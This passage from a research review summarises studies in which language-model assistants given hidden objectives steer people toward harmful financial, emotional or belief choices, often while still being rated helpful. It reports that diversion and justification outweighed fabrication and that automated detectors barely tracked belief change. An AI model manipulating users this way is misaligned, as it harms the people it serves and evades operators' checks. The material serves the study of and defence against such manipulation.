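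Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 participants to one of three language-model assistants. One aimed to benefit the user, one had a hidden objective, and one had both a hidden objective and a set of psychological strategies. Participants discussed imaginary financial or emotional problems with the assistant. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, which participants rated before and after the conversation.

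| Result | Neutral assistant | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best option, financial | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Rated the assistant helpful, financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |

These figures come from the results section. The abstract gives 35.8 per cent instead of 28.3 and 62.3 instead of 61.4, but the effect is large either way. Adding psychological strategies to the hidden objective made little difference to people's choices.

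In the financial scenarios, most people rated the assistant helpful even when it was steering them towards a harmful purchase, so satisfaction is an unreliable safeguard. Without any prompting, 13 per cent of those whose assistant had only a hidden objective mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29 per cent of those whose assistant also had strategies. Fabricated information made up 3.9 per cent of the strategic assistant's responses in the financial scenarios, compared with 23.1 per cent for diversion and 15.8 per cent for justification. A check for false statements would therefore miss much of what it was doing.

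Sabour and colleagues varied whether the assistant worked for or against the user, but they decided in advance which option was best. The experiment therefore didn't depend on whether an assistant knew what a particular person wanted.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, used more everyday questions and a larger sample. The 1,035 participants each chose a question, such as whether mental health apps help people, and discussed it with GPT-4o for 5 to 10 turns. Some versions of the model had a hidden incentive that served the system's owner, some had one meant to benefit people, and some had none. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100, for example that paid mental health tools are generally more effective than free practices.

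Participants' ratings moved by almost 16 points on average, but that figure counts movement in either direction and includes conversations without a hidden incentive. In a separate comparison, people in the harmful-incentive groups were "twice as likely" to shift towards the harmful belief, with an odds ratio of 2.01. As in the delivery study, this is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 40 per cent of people would otherwise shift that way, doubling the odds would raise the share to 57 per cent, not 80.

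The effect of a conversation was hard to judge from its wording. Shen and colleagues applied four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion to the transcripts. Only an overall rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the belief change, and the correlation was weak, at 0.137. Language models' direct predictions of the change correlated with it at about 0.4 to 0.5. An operator who wants to know whether its assistant misleads people therefore has to measure what people believe or choose afterwards. Participants gave their second rating immediately after the conversation, so the study doesn't show how long the changes last.

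*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) used a similar measure in four studies. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model argued either for it or against it. Starting with undecided people lets researchers compare the two directions fairly, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. After the final measurements, the model corrected its false claims in a second conversation with the participants it had deceived.

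One possible defence is to tell users when they are being steered. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that discloses manipulation during a conversation, and uses the change in users' beliefs to test whether disclosure reduces the manipulation's effect. This needs testing because disclosure can fail. When Caglar and colleagues told people that a designer wanted them to pass advertisements, most chose the route past the advertisements.

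### Assigned goals and the missing comparison

These experiments mostly relied on goals or outcomes that the researchers had assigned. A cost profile lets researchers say which answer is correct, but it also removes much of the difficulty of deciding how much each outcome matters. The participants in the delivery study could multiply seconds and collisions by their stated costs. Someone deciding how long a delay they would accept to avoid a collision has no such list, and may change their mind on seeing the figures. Real stakes could also make people check an agent's choice more carefully than they would for a small payment. Assigned goals may therefore make people look better or worse at judging an agent than they would be in practice.

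The choice of measure matters as much as where the goal came from. Students who lost out in a joint decision became more satisfied after a true explanation, while users still mostly rated an assistant helpful when it had steered them towards harmful purchases. In the Ms. Pacman study, people's ratings of their own understanding did not reflect their accuracy. Of the experiments with assigned preferences, only the delivery study asked people to judge an agent's choice by a goal the agent might not share and then checked whether they were right.

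None of these experiments varied both whether the goals matched and whether the agent had information about the human's goal. Sukkerd and colleagues varied the match, but their program never used a separate record of the participant's preferences. In the study by Zehtabi and colleagues, the program always had the participant's preferences and always overrode them. Shen and colleagues came closest, by varying the hidden incentive and giving some versions of the model a profile of the participant's personality, values and life goals. But such a profile doesn't state what the person wants from a particular answer, and their main analyses were about how well programs can predict a change in belief.

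The missing experiment could use the two routes through the building, North and South, and add a third, West. A robot with *k* = 20 would give explanations to people with *k* = 5 or *k* = 20, knowing the person's weight in some cases but not in others, and each person would then choose a route. Knowing the weight should help most when the goals differ, because the robot could then tell someone with *k* = 5 about South. The benefit might disappear if the robot's maker rewarded it for getting people to accept North, since it could use the same knowledge to choose which comparison to leave out. Testing whether knowing the weight helps more when the goals differ would require about four times as many answers as detecting a simple effect of the same size, and the delivery study was too small even to show whether explanations help.
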